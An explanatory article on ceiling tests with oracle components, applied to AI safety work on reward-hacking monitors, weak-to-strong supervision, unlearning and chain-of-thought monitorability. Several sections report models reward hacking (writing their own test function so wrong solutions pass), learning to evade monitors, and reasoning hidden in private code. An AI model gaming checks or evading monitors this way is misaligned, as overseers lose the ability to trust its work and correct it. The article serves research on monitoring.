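# Ground-truth ceiling tests in AI safety research

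## What a ground-truth ceiling test is

A ground-truth ceiling test is an experiment that estimates the most an idea could achieve before anyone builds it. Researchers use a stand-in that reads the correct answers directly in place of the unbuilt component, then measure how much better the whole system does. Engineers use the method to decide which part of a machine-learning system to improve. AI safety researchers apply it to proposals for catching or preventing bad behaviour in AI models.

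Suppose a team expects to spend a year building a monitor, a system that flags bad behaviour by an AI model. If even a perfect monitor would barely help, the team should spend the year on something else. It can find this out early if it has a set of cases with known right answers. In his lecture *Ceiling Analysis*, the Stanford computer scientist Andrew Ng describes two engineers who spent about eighteen months on better ways to remove the background from images for a computer-vision application. They devised very complicated algorithms and got (Ng thinks) one research paper out of the work, but then found that it made no great difference to the application. If they had removed the backgrounds by hand from some test images and checked whether accuracy improved, they might have known this before they started.

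### Headroom and share recovered

Ground truth means the correct label or answer for a case. The experimenter knows it, but a system in ordinary use usually has no access to it. For example, someone who sets a model programming problems can keep a full set of tests and so know which solutions work. Often, though, people write the labels, and people disagree. A ceiling measured against such labels is only as reliable as the labels. In his letter *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*, Ng advises that when people score well below 100% against labels that a person wrote, the labels may need redefining.

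The stand-in that reads the ground truth goes by the name of oracle. (The word has nothing to do here with "oracle AI", a name for a hypothetical question-answering machine.) The baseline is the result without the proposed method, and the ceiling is the result with the oracle in place. Ceiling minus baseline gives the headroom, which is the largest improvement on offer. Once somebody has a realistic version that works without the answers, one more formula says how much of the headroom it gained:

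share recovered = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

For example, if a system gets 60% of cases right at baseline and 80% with an oracle, the headroom is 20 points. A realistic method that reaches 75% recovers 15 of those 20 points, a share of 0.75. The formula also works when a lower score is better. If a model cheats on 80% of tasks with no monitor, 0% with an oracle monitor and 20% with a real one, the share is (20 − 80) / (0 − 80), which is also 0.75.

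The fraction of headroom recovered can mislead on its own. Recovering 90% of a one-point headroom gains only 0.9 points, whereas recovering 30% of a twenty-point headroom gains six. Safety experiments also tend to need separate calculations for bad behaviour and useful performance, because a monitor can eliminate cheating but also prevent the model from learning anything about its task.

### Ng's face-recognition example

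In the Stanford lecture slides *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng uses the example of a system that identifies a person from a photograph. The system is a pipeline, meaning that each component feeds the next. It removes the background, finds the face, and picks out the eyes, nose and mouth. A final classifier (logistic regression, a simple statistical model) uses those features to name the person. Ng marks the example as contrived, and its figures are illustrative, not measured.

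The whole system gets 85% of the test images right, and Ng wants to know which components account for the other 15 points. He first supplies the true background for the test images by hand and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. He then adds the true position of the face, then that of the eyes, and so on through the remaining components, keeping each earlier correction in place.

| True answers supplied, cumulatively | System accuracy | Gain over the row above (points) |
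|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | |
| Background removal | 85.1% | 0.1 |
| Face detection | 91% | 5.9 |
| Eyes | 95% | 4 |
| Nose | 96% | 1 |
| Mouth | 97% | 1 |
| Final classifier | 100% | 3 |

Ng concludes that face detection and eye segmentation leave the most room for improvement. Working on background removal is probably a waste of effort, since even a perfect version adds only 0.1 percentage points. The last row is always 100% because the true output of the final stage is the correct answer.

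A tenth of a point is also hard to measure. Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a handbook for engineering teams, warns that 100 examples are too few to tell a 90.0% classifier from a 90.1% one, and says that a good chance of detecting such a difference requires around 10,000. With headroom that small, the share recovered is close to meaningless, because the formula divides by a number that may be mostly noise.

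Ng also teaches a shorter example that needs only counting. A cat classifier has a 10% error rate, and a colleague proposes a project to stop it from mistaking dogs for cats. The team should first spend a few minutes counting how many of 100 mistakes are dogs. If five are, completely solving the dog problem would cut the error rate from 10% to 9.5%, and months of work look hard to justify. If fifty are, it would cut the error rate to 5%.

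The arithmetic works only if each mistake has one cause. In Ng's fuller illustration, 43% of the mistakes are pictures of big cats such as lions and 61% are blurry. These add up to more than 100% because a picture can be both. A classifier that has been made good with blur may still get a blurry picture of a lion wrong.

### Why the order of substitution matters

Overlapping causes also complicate the face-recognition table. In Stanford University's *MachineLearning Lecture11*, a transcript of Ng teaching this material, a student asked whether a different order would give the same answer. Ng replied that it wasn't guaranteed to, and that in practice people often just choose one order.

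His own example shows how much the order of substitution can change the results. Suppose he had supplied the true eyes, nose and mouth first. If the final classifier reads only those features, accuracy would rise from 85% to 97% in one step. Supplying the true position of the face after that would add nothing, because no remaining stage uses it. Face detection, which had the largest gain in the table, would then get no credit, even though the system is the same.

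The order in which oracles are added can also favor the later stage. If a two-stage system fails on 15 of 100 images, it might fail on four because only stage A went wrong, four because only stage B did, and seven because both did. An oracle for A then fixes four images, and adding an oracle for B fixes eleven more, because the seven shared failures need both oracles. If the oracle for B is added first, it fixes four and the oracle for A fixes eleven.

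Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, found this effect in real object detectors, programs that locate and name the things in a picture. They sorted detection errors into six types and defined an oracle for each that repairs only that type. The standard evaluation toolkit for COCO, a widely used image benchmark, repaired error types cumulatively. When they swapped the order of two repairs, the apparent importance of background errors (cases where the detector reports an object in empty background) dropped sharply. Part of the reason is how repairs affect precision, the fraction of a detector's reports that are right. Once other repairs have removed most false reports, removing the rest raises precision by much more.

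Their remedy is to apply one oracle at a time to the unmodified system, record the gain, and remove the oracle before trying the next. Ng mentioned a similar habit to his student, which was to remove one component and put it back before removing another. The argument for testing each oracle separately is that no team completely fixes one kind of error before starting on the next, so a gain measured with other errors perfectly repaired would not reflect any team's actual situation.

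Ng is less concerned about order in *Machine Learning Yearning*, where he expects swapping two components to change the results slightly and considers either order good guidance. Bolya and colleagues have a measured case for testing each component alone, so that seems the safer default for a team deciding about one component. But separate tests miss failures that need both repairs. In the example with 15 failures, they miss seven such images, and the separate gains add up to only eight. A team that suspects two components fail together should also run both oracles at once.

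### Machine-learning ideas behind the safety tests

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward is only a proxy for what the designers want. For example, designers who want a program that works might reward the model for writing one that passes the tests.

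Reward hacking means getting high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. *Steering RL Training*, a report on coding experiments, gives an example. The environment checked each solution by calling a test function, and the model could include its own version of that function in its answer. During training, the model learned to write tests that its wrong solutions would pass. Some researchers use the term more broadly. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* applies it to any case in which an AI gets high reward without following the developer's intent, including sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

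A reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that nobody can measure directly. Researchers rely on proxies as much as training procedures do. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends grounding research in a proxy task to guard against self-deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of that proposal, warns of Goodhart's law: the more one optimises a proxy, the more likely it is to drift from the goal it should track.

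A monitor can look for bad behaviour in a model's output (the final text or code), its chain of thought (the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer), or its activations (the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes text). In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI had one language model read another's chain of thought for signs of reward hacking, and found that a weaker model could usefully monitor a stronger one.

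A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and is trained on activations from labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score another model's output. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used both as monitors in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Their probe gives a score from 0 to 1 and their judge a score from 0 to 10, and a threshold on each score determines whether the monitor flags an attempt. They set the thresholds so that the monitor would wrongly flag about 5% of innocent examples in a validation set. During training, a flag can reduce the reward for an attempt or remove the attempt from the training data.

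### Perfect components, perfect supervision and perfectly achieved proxies

Safety researchers supply the right answers at different points in a system, and the choice affects what the result means.

The test most similar to Ng's exercise trains a model with a perfect component, such as an oracle monitor that flags every case of reward hacking and nothing else. *Steering RL Training* could use such a monitor because the experimenters had the full tests for every problem, so they could count a solution as a hack if it passed only the test function that the model had written. Reward hacking almost disappeared and coding performance held up. The post therefore called the aim "theoretically possible", but warned that many real cases offer no ground truth to monitor with. Experimenters can also simulate imperfect monitors by flipping some of the ground-truth labels at random, so that the monitor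 is right 90% or 70% of the time.

Ng supplies true answers to a finished system and reruns it on a test set, whereas an oracle monitor acts during training. The monitor therefore changes the model that training produces, and a different training run could give a different ceiling. Wong and colleagues ran every experiment ten times, partly because reward hacking emerges earlier in some runs than in others.

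In tests with perfect supervision, the training labels are the true answers. The best-known version comes from Burns and colleagues, who studied how well a capable model can learn from a less capable one in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the steps. Researchers first train a small model, the weak supervisor, on true labels, and its performance is the baseline. They then have it label new examples and train a large model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on true labels, and its performance is the ceiling. Burns and colleagues call the share of the gap between baseline and ceiling that the student closes the "performance gap recovered". It equals the student's score minus the weak supervisor's, divided by the ceiling model's score minus the weak supervisor's.

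Other methods can outperform training on true labels, so the "ceiling" is not a strict upper bound. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports such a case for reward models, which learn to score outputs as a person would. When the test data came from the same source as the training data, a weakly supervised method called ANCHOR scored on average 0.11 points higher than the model trained on true labels. This tiny margin may well be due to chance, but it puts the share recovered above one, which could not happen with a true upper bound.

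The ceiling also depends on where the true labels come from. On data from a new source, ANCHOR fell 5.45 points short of a model trained on true labels from that source. Models trained on true labels from the original source also fell short, by 5.22 points on average across the same kind of test. Most of ANCHOR's gap therefore reflects the change of data, but a researcher who saw only the 5.45-point gap could easily blame the weak labels.

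In a test with a perfectly achieved proxy, experimenters make a method meet its own target exactly, or as nearly as they can, and then check whether the result is what they wanted. Ng's slides contain an early relative of this test. He and his students used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a controller, which they then used to fly an autonomous helicopter. Its target was to minimise a cost function, the squared distance between the helicopter's actual and intended positions. If the controller flies badly in both the simulator and the real world, Ng has a good human pilot fly the helicopter and computes the same cost. If the pilot's cost is lower, the learning algorithm is not minimising the cost well enough and needs work. If the pilot flies better but has a higher cost, the algorithm is working and the cost function is wrong, so minimising it further would not help.

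In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on unlearning, the attempt to remove a capability from a trained model. Many unlearning methods in effect aim to make the model's outputs look like those of a model that never saw the unwanted material. The researchers trained such a model from scratch on filtered data, then trained the original model to copy its outputs until the two agreed almost perfectly. With a little further training, the copy regained the capability much faster than the filtered-data model learned it, so matching the outputs had still left the capability easy to recover.

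### What a low or a high result suggests

If an oracle monitor barely reduces reward hacking, a real monitor used in the same way probably has little to offer, and the team can drop the project or find a different use for the flags. If perfect supervision improves results only slightly, the labels already in use are nearly good enough and the obstacle lies elsewhere, perhaps in the model or in the range of the data. A failed proxy test is more damaging than either result, because one clear case in which a method hits its target but misses the goal shows that optimising the target, however well, does not guarantee the goal.

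A low result applies only to the component as part of the system tested. *Machine Learning Yearning* describes a self-driving car with one component that detects cars, another that detects pedestrians and a third that plans the path. Each performs about as well as a person given the same inputs, but the car drives far worse than a person would. Ng concludes that the planner lacks information it needs, such as the position of the lane markings. Replacing the car detector with an oracle would barely improve the driving in such a system. Detecting cars would still matter to safe driving, but the pipeline's design would be at fault.

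High headroom justifies further work on a component, but it doesn't show how hard the component would be to improve. In Ng's table, a perfect face detector adds 5.9 points. The oracle standing in for that detector got its answers from a person who could see the face. Ng says this kind of analysis works best on tasks people can do, and that some of it doesn't apply to other tasks. Safety researchers often work close to the limit of what people can do, and they may want a monitor precisely because nobody can check the model's work by hand.

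Another problem with reasoning from a perfect monitor to a good one is that two monitors with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested this with training labels. They introduced errors into ground-truth labels to make several sets that all had the weak supervisor's error rate but differed in which examples were wrong. The large model's results varied widely between sets. It often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but when trained on the weak supervisor's real errors, it often improved for a while and then began to reproduce them.

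The problem is worse for a monitor used in training, because the model gains reward whenever it finds behaviour that the monitor misses. Researchers call the result evasion, a learned change in the model's behaviour or activations that makes the monitor miss what it should flag. A model can learn to exploit the errors of a probe or an LLM judge because they follow patterns, while a simulated monitor's errors are random. Wong and colleagues found that their realistic monitors were worse at suppressing reward hacking than simulated monitors of similar or lower accuracy. Even a ceiling test that allows for an imperfect monitor can therefore overestimate how well a team's real monitor will work.

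## Theory: what knowing the ceiling is worth

A ceiling test takes time and money, which a team must spend before it knows whether the method it has in mind is worth building. In decision analysis, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, the value of information is how much it improves, on average, the choice that follows. If a team would make the same choice whatever the test showed, the test is worth nothing for that choice, even if the result is interesting.

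### Perfect and imperfect information

The standard calculation comes from *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961). A decision maker lists the available acts, the possible states of the world, the available experiments and the possible outcomes of each experiment. They then assign a numerical value to every combination and a probability to every state and outcome.

Raiffa and Schlaifer use the term preposterior analysis for evaluating an experiment before anyone runs it. For each possible outcome, one finds the act that would be best after seeing that outcome and calculates its expected payoff. The average of these payoffs, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is the expected payoff of running the experiment and then choosing. The value of the information is this average minus the best expected payoff available without the experiment.

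If the experiment would reveal the truth completely, this difference is the expected value of perfect information:

value of perfect information = (expected payoff when choosing after learning the truth) − (best expected payoff when choosing now)

Most experiments give only evidence about the truth. The expected value of imperfect information has the same form:

value of imperfect information = (expected payoff when choosing after seeing the result) − (best expected payoff when choosing now)

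Before subtracting the cost of the experiment, neither perfect nor imperfect information can have negative value, because a decision maker can always ignore the result. Imperfect information is also never worth more than perfect information about the same thing.

Teachers often describe perfect information as the advice of a clairvoyant. In their lecture notes *Value of Information*, van Dorp and Mazzuchi (2006) point out that the chance of a clairvoyant predicting a rise in the stock market must equal the chance of a rise. Likewise, a team that puts the chance of high headroom at 30% must put the chance of a perfect ceiling test finding it at 30%. The prospect of a good result is therefore no extra reason to believe in the project.

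### A funding example

Suppose a funder is considering a project to build a monitor. The project costs 10, in the same units as its benefits. The funder expects the monitor to recover half the headroom, the gap between the baseline and what a perfect monitor would achieve. Nobody has measured the headroom, but the funder thinks it is worth 40 with probability 0.3 and 5 otherwise.

Without a test, the expected headroom is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 5 = 15.5. Half of that is 7.75, which is less than the cost of 10, so the funder should reject the project, which gives a net payoff of 0.

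Now suppose the funder can learn the ceiling first. If the headroom is 40, the project will return 20, for a net gain of 10. If it is 5, the project would return only 2.5 and lose 7.5, so the funder turns it down. The funder therefore gains 10 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise, an average of 3. Choosing without the test is worth 0, so the funder should pay up to 3 for it.

If the probability of high headroom is 0.6 instead, the expected return rises to 13, so the funder should back the project even without a test, for an expected net gain of 3. Testing first would give a gain of 10 with probability 0.6, an average of 6 before the cost of the test. The information is again worth 3, this time because it gives the funder a 0.4 chance of avoiding a loss of 7.5 on a bad project. In the original case, its value came from identifying a good project that the funder would otherwise have rejected.

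| Probability of high headroom | Expected net payoff, choosing now | Expected net payoff, testing first | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 (reject) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0 (reject) | 3 | 3 |
| 0.43 | about 0 (either) | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.6 | 3 (fund) | 6 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 8.25 (fund) | 9 | 0.75 |

The test is most valuable at a probability of about 0.43, where funding the project without it would just break even. It has little value to a funder who is already nearly sure either way.

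These figures assume that the test measures headroom perfectly. Suppose instead that it is right four times in five, whether the headroom is high or low. With the original probability of 0.3, the funder will see a correct high result with probability 0.24 and a false one with probability 0.14. Backing the project after every high result then gains 0.24 × 10 and loses 0.14 × 7.5, which leaves 1.35, less than half the value of a perfect test.

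A test that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing here. A high result would raise the funder's probability of high headroom from 30% to about 39%, but the project breaks even at 43%, so the funder would still decline. This matters for tests on reward hacking, where a single training run is imperfect evidence of the ceiling. Repeating the run improves the evidence but adds to the cost.

### When no result would change the choice

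Before paying for a test, a funder can calculate the headroom at which the project would break even by dividing the project's cost by the share of the headroom it should recover. In the example, this is 10 / 0.5 = 20. The test is useful only because the headroom could be above or below 20.

If the project cost 2, it would return 2.5 even with low headroom, so the funder should go ahead without testing. If it cost 25, it would return only 20 even with high headroom, so the funder should refuse without testing. The test therefore has value only if the project costs between 2.5 and 20. Even then, it has no value for this choice if a lab has already promised to build the monitor whatever happens, although the result might still help the lab decide how to use the monitor.

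Writing down in advance the result that would end a project can help keep researchers from finding a reason to carry on after a bad test. The pseudonymous contestant trim_qewas (2026), in *Measuring the Ceiling of a Method Class*, did this in a competition to predict the average output of random neural networks. The contestant ran ceiling tests on parts of a prediction method and compared each result with a threshold set beforehand.

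The unreviewed report also describes a case where the contestant skipped this step. Over three working sessions, the contestant compared several ways to approximate one correction in the method without checking how much a perfect correction would help. The contestant then ran the exact correction once, found that it would improve accuracy by a factor of at most 1.19, or 3.2% in the competition's score, and stopped work on all of the approximations.

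### Steinhardt's order for research tasks

A research project usually involves several uncertain steps, and a ceiling test is only one thing a team could do first. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt discusses how to order such steps. He used to start with the easy parts, but he often hit a fundamental obstacle when he reached the hard part and had to throw away the whole plan, including the easy work he had finished.

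Steinhardt advises starting with whichever part of a project is most informative per unit of time. This isn't always the hardest part, because "hard" can mean either likely to fail or slow. His two methods for estimating informativeness per unit of time both assume that every step must succeed for the project to succeed.

One way to decide which task to do first is to calculate the expected time saved by each order. Say an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard task takes four hours and has a 40% chance. If the easy task comes first, there is a 10% chance that it fails and the team can skip the four-hour task, which saves 24 minutes on average. If the hard task comes first, there is a 60% chance of saving 30 minutes, which saves 18 minutes on average, so the easy task should come first. If the hard task took only two hours, doing the easy task first would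 save only 12 minutes on average, and the hard task should come first.

The other way is to calculate a failure rate. It treats failure as something that can show itself at any moment during a task, with a constant chance per minute:

failure rate = −ln(probability of success) / time

The team then takes the tasks from the highest rate to the lowest. For the same two tasks, the rates are about 0.21 per hour for the easy one and 0.23 for the hard one, so the hard task should now come first by a small margin. The two methods disagree because the time-saved method assumes a team learns of failure only at the end of a task. Steinhardt thinks both methods' assumptions are probably somewhat wrong in practice. He also says that his numbers are made up and that nobody can estimate such chances very well.

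A short ceiling test looks worthwhile by either method. Suppose the test takes two days, has a 70% chance of ending the project, and comes before 60 days of building. Running it first saves an expected 42 days of building and adds at most two days of testing.

Steinhardt also advises researchers to look for information about a task before trying to complete it. For instance, they might download a few thousand examples and check whether these have the right properties before preparing a whole dataset. He calls this de-risking, and his basic pattern is to de-risk every component as far as feasible before building any in full.

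In a list of practical ideas, Steinhardt expressly recommends oracle runs under another name, saying that measuring "ceilings" is often useful in empirical work. His example is a system with three interacting components, one of them difficult to build. The researcher can start with a prototype that uses a "cheating" version of that component, perhaps one that looks at the test set. Steinhardt also recommends measuring baselines.

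He makes an exception to this recommendation when the main uncertainty is whether anyone can make a particular component work well. Cheating on that component may then be counterproductive, and it may be better to cheat on everything else. Suppose our funder already knows that the headroom is worth 40 but doesn't know whether a real monitor would recover half of it, which has probability 0.3, or only a tenth. The expected return is 8.8, so the funder would reject the project. The funder would learn nothing new from testing an oracle monitor. A trial that revealed the share a real monitor would recover would be worth 3, the same as the ceiling test in the original example.

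The evidence that this way of working helps is mostly Steinhardt's own experience. He says he made little progress for over a year before adopting it and then finished a project every four months on average, though other changes contributed. His estimate that readers could at least double their productivity depends on that experience, but the arithmetic for ordering tasks doesn't.

### Perez's use of the idea in alignment research

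Ethan Perez of Anthropic applies Steinhardt's argument to language model experiments in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024). He quotes the advice to "reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate" and notes that sometimes the fastest way is to send a chatbot a single message. He estimates that the quickest test of an idea can yield at least ten times as much information per unit of time as a large training run.

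He tells researchers to try an idea in roughly this order:

1. Send 10 to 100 messages to various models in a chat interface, and improve the prompt.
2. Add a few hand-written examples of the desired behaviour to the prompt, then many examples from a labelled dataset.
3. Draw several answers from the model and keep the best one according to a classifier or reward model (best-of-N sampling).
4. Train the model further on labelled examples.
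5. Use reinforcement learning, generally as a last resort because it is slow and needs complicated code.

None of these steps is an oracle run, and Perez doesn't recommend one in the tips. The closest is best-of-N sampling, which he suggests before reinforcement learning because it quickly shows what high-reward answers look like and whether anything is wrong with the reward function. But a classifier or reward model, which can be wrong, picks the answers without using the true ones, so the result is not a ceiling in the sense used here.

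Perez also says that his tips don't cover how to choose a project, which he discusses in an interview, *How I select alignment research projects*. There he describes sending colleagues a two-page proposal for comment. The most relevant feedback at that stage is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it were extremely successful. The reviewers are judging the project's best case without running an experiment.

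A commenter on the interview thought that Perez's method amounted to starting from what seems quick and easy and paying attention to what other people talk about, and that this would produce publications with almost no effect on the field. Perez replied that his approach suits only people who think some existing research agendas are promising and need more work.

That dispute concerns which problems to choose, and fast experiments alone can't settle it. A team can learn in an afternoon that a prompted model spots some reward hacking and still not know whether spotting all of it would improve training. Only a ceiling test addresses that question, so it makes sense to add one to Perez's sequence before the expensive training steps.

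The clearest advice to test the ceiling early comes from outside safety research. In *Baselines and Oracles*, the machine-learning researcher Ofir Nachum recommends implementing a few baselines and a few oracles at the start of work on a new problem. He had spent two months trying to improve how his model represented its input. He then gave the model an "ideal" representation based on his own knowledge of the task, and it did no better than his early results. He concluded that he had already solved that part and that the remaining difficulty lay elsewhere. A representation that seems ideal to a person may not be the best one for a model, so his oracle was less certain than true labels would be. Still, he could have run this check two months earlier with little effort.

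### Objections to testing first

The funding example assumes that a monitor will recover half the headroom, but that share is a guess, and a ceiling test doesn't measure it directly. If the headroom is worth 5, a project that costs 10 will lose money even if it recovers all of it, as long as the oracle's result is a true upper bound. The funder needs the guess only when the headroom is high, and then any share above a quarter covers the cost.

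The guess doesn't have to be precise either. If the share is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, regardless of the headroom, the average is still 0.5 and the ceiling test is still worth 3. Learning the share as well before choosing would raise the value only to 3.3.

A biased guess about the share recovered does more harm. Headroom may remain high because the problem is difficult, so the share recovered may be lowest where the headroom is greatest. If the headroom is worth 40 and a monitor would recover only a fifth of it, the project returns 8, and a funder who assumed it would recover half would fund it and lose 2 after every high result. Real monitors have done worse against reward hacking than simulated ones of similar accuracy, so a funder would be wise to guess low.

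Some projects are valuable for what they teach, and a low ceiling could lead researchers to drop them too early. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how scientific labs allocate their resources, supports the general worry. In its simulations, labs that didn't explore would have produced substantially less work and received substantially fewer citations. But a ceiling test is also a form of exploration, and it may teach more than a failed attempt to build something. Steinhardt argues that a failed attempt may rule out only 0.1% of the ways to carry out an approach. Showing that even a perfect component wouldn't help rules out many more, at least in the system tested.

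The funder can also count the lessons as part of the payoff. In the original example, suppose the project would teach something worth 3 regardless of headroom. Its expected net payoff rises from −2.25 to 0.75, so the funder should back it even without a test, and the ceiling test is worth 3.15 because it could still prevent a loss. If the lessons are worth more than 7.5, the project has a positive net payoff even with low headroom, so the test can't change the funder's decision. The weakness of this reply is that people rarely know what a project will teach them, so a researcher who is fond of an idea can always justify it by estimating the value of its lessons at more than 7.5.

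The most practical difficulty is that the oracle needs cases with known answers, and creating them may take as much work as building the method. Steinhardt's example assumes that the cheating version is easy to substitute. For trim_qewas, each ceiling measurement took about fifteen minutes, and 54 of them ruled out 54 families of methods. But the contestant could estimate the true answers by running the networks on many random inputs, which isn't possible for a team that wants to know whether a model has deceived its users.

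Even measurements that took little effort went wrong in that competition. One test restored the true value at every layer of the network, which stopped errors from building up. No real method could do this, and the test's score estimates were wrong by a factor of eleven as a result. Of the contestant's 396 recorded findings, 51 refuted earlier ones. Estimates of the effort a test takes should include the time a team spends checking its oracle.

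Often, though, a team would have to bear much of this cost anyway. A team that builds a monitor will need labelled cases to measure how much the monitor misses and how often it raises a false alarm. Making those cases first moves the expense earlier, and the oracle run then adds fairly little. Several projects may also share one setting. If it costs 9 to build and a ceiling test is worth 3 to each project, four projects together can justify building it even though one alone can't.

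Delay still counts against a setting that is slow to set up. Perez considers a month of setup before the first experiment a red flag, and says it should prompt a search for a simpler experiment with a similar signal. He allows exceptions for very good ideas and suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a common way to train chatbots, may have been one. A team facing a month's work on ground truth could start with a small set of hand-labelled cases. This would give a noisier estimate of the ceiling, but that may be enough if the result is far from the break-even point.

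## Theory: when ground truth sets a true upper bound on a monitor

On average, free information can't hurt a decision maker, who can always ignore it. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds earlier forms of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. The theorem doesn't cover AI training, so it doesn't guarantee that a model trained with the true answers will do at least as well as one trained without them.

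### Good's theorem and its limits

Let e stand for a possible result of a free observation, P(e) for its probability, and U(a | e) for the expected utility of act a given that result. Good's theorem compares two values:

value of choosing now = max over a of [Σ P(e) U(a | e)]

value of looking first = Σ P(e) [max over a of U(a | e)]

The second value is never smaller than the first.

The proof assumes an ideal decision maker, who revises beliefs by conditionalization (the new probability of a claim is its old probability given the evidence) and then picks the act with the highest expected utility. It also assumes that making the observation uses up no resources and doesn't affect anything on which the success of the acts depends. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes. For instance, looking at the answers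 harms a contestant in a quiz that pays only those who haven't seen them. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to uncertain evidence.

A reinforcement learning algorithm follows a fixed update rule, so unlike this kind of decision maker, it can't ignore a reward that slows its learning. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. Suppose it compares 16 attempts by a model that solves the problem 2% of the time, and the true reward gives credit only for a correct solution. All 16 attempts fail with probability 0.98^16, or about 72%, and the algorithm then learns nothing from the true reward. The model might learn more from a less accurate reward that gives credit for partial progress.

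Using an oracle monitor in training changes the behaviour it monitors, which violates the condition in Good's theorem that observing must not affect the outcome. The result is therefore a reference point rather than an upper bound, and another training method could beat it. The theorem still applies to the funder who reads the result.

### The best possible reader of a chain of thought

A true upper bound does exist if the monitored model stays fixed and the only thing that varies is the monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derive one for monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Their setup has four variables:

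- X is the prompt.
- Z is the chain of thought.
- O is the output that follows it.
- Y is the attribute the monitor should detect, such as whether the output is a hack.

They write π(O | X, Z) for the probability that the model produces output O after prompt X and reasoning Z. The true labelling rule, g(Y | X, O), gives the probability of each label for an output. Their Bayes-optimal monitor knows both π and g. It reads the prompt and the reasoning but not the output, so it averages over the outputs that might follow:

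m(Y | X, Z) = average of g(Y | X, O) over outputs O drawn from π(O | X, Z)

It then reports the more likely label, which gives the highest accuracy possible from X and Z alone. For example, if a certain chain of thought leads to a hack 70% of the time, the monitor reports a hack and is right 70% of the time.

This ceiling can be well below the 100% accuracy of an oracle monitor, which reads the true labels. Anwar and colleagues give the example of reasoning that perfectly describes a correct recursive algorithm. Whether the program crashes may depend on how the code passes a large matrix between functions, which isn't fixed until the model writes the code. In such cases, a monitor that reads only the reasoning can't know whether the program will crash. An oracle run is therefore likely to overstate how well a chain-of-thought monitor can perform, even before allowing for the monitor's own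 mistakes.

### How much the reasoning can add

A monitor may be able to guess a lot from the prompt alone. Anwar and colleagues define the uplift, δ, as the accuracy of the Bayes-optimal chain-of-thought monitor minus the accuracy of the best monitor that sees only the prompt. They prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

Here I(Y; Z | X) is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which reading Z reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who has already read X. It is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Answering a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely takes one bit of information, which is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

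The lower limit of zero follows from Good's inequality, with verdicts as the acts and a payoff of one for a correct verdict. The upper limit holds because reading the reasoning can improve a verdict only by shifting the probabilities of the labels, and Pinsker's inequality limits how far a given amount of information can shift them.

If the reasoning carries 0.02 nats of information about the attribute, the uplift is at most √0.04 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. For a yes/no attribute, the uplift can't exceed 50 points, because the best prompt-only monitor is right at least half the time. The formula reaches 50 points at 0.125 nats, so it doesn't tighten the limit above that.

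The formula can stop being useful much sooner. If a model hacks on 5% of attempts whatever the prompt, a monitor that never flags anything is right 95% of the time. The reasoning can then add at most five percentage points of accuracy, and the formula already allows a gain that large at 0.00125 nats. The small possible gain reflects the use of accuracy as a measure more than the quality of the monitor, since those five points may include every hack.

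The square-root bound is loose even when the monitor has little information. In an appendix, Anwar and colleagues use Fano's inequality to find the least information a monitor needs for a given accuracy. For an evenly balanced yes/no attribute, 70% accuracy takes at least 0.119 bits (0.082 nats), 90% takes 0.531 bits and 99% takes 0.919 bits. The square-root formula alone would allow 70% accuracy with only 0.02 nats, but Fano's inequality limits accuracy at that level to about 60%.

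To use either bound, a team has to estimate I(Y; Z | X), which normally requires labelled cases. The estimate applies only to the current model, because further training changes π and therefore the ceiling. Outsiders may not have the data to make an estimate. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that frontier developers publish four indicators, including monitors' detection and uplift, and reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind covers all four.

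### Information gap and elicitation error

A real monitor doesn't know π or g. In the analysis by Anwar and colleagues, it has its own prediction of the output, q(O | X, Z), and its own judgement of whether an output has the attribute, v(Y | X, O). Its accuracy falls short of the Bayes-optimal monitor's by at most √(2ε), where ε measures how far its label probabilities are from the optimal ones, and

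ε ≤ information gap + elicitation error

information gap = average of KL(π ‖ q)

elicitation error = average of KL(g ‖ v)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are the same. The information gap is large when the monitor can't tell from the reasoning what the model will do, perhaps because the reasoning is in a private code. The elicitation error is large when the monitor would misjudge the output even if it knew exactly what the output would be. This can happen when its instructions define a hack vaguely or when a plausible excuse in the reasoning misleads it. *Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It*, a 2025 workshop paper, gives two similar requirements, that the reasoning contain enough information about the attribute and that the monitor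 be able to extract it.

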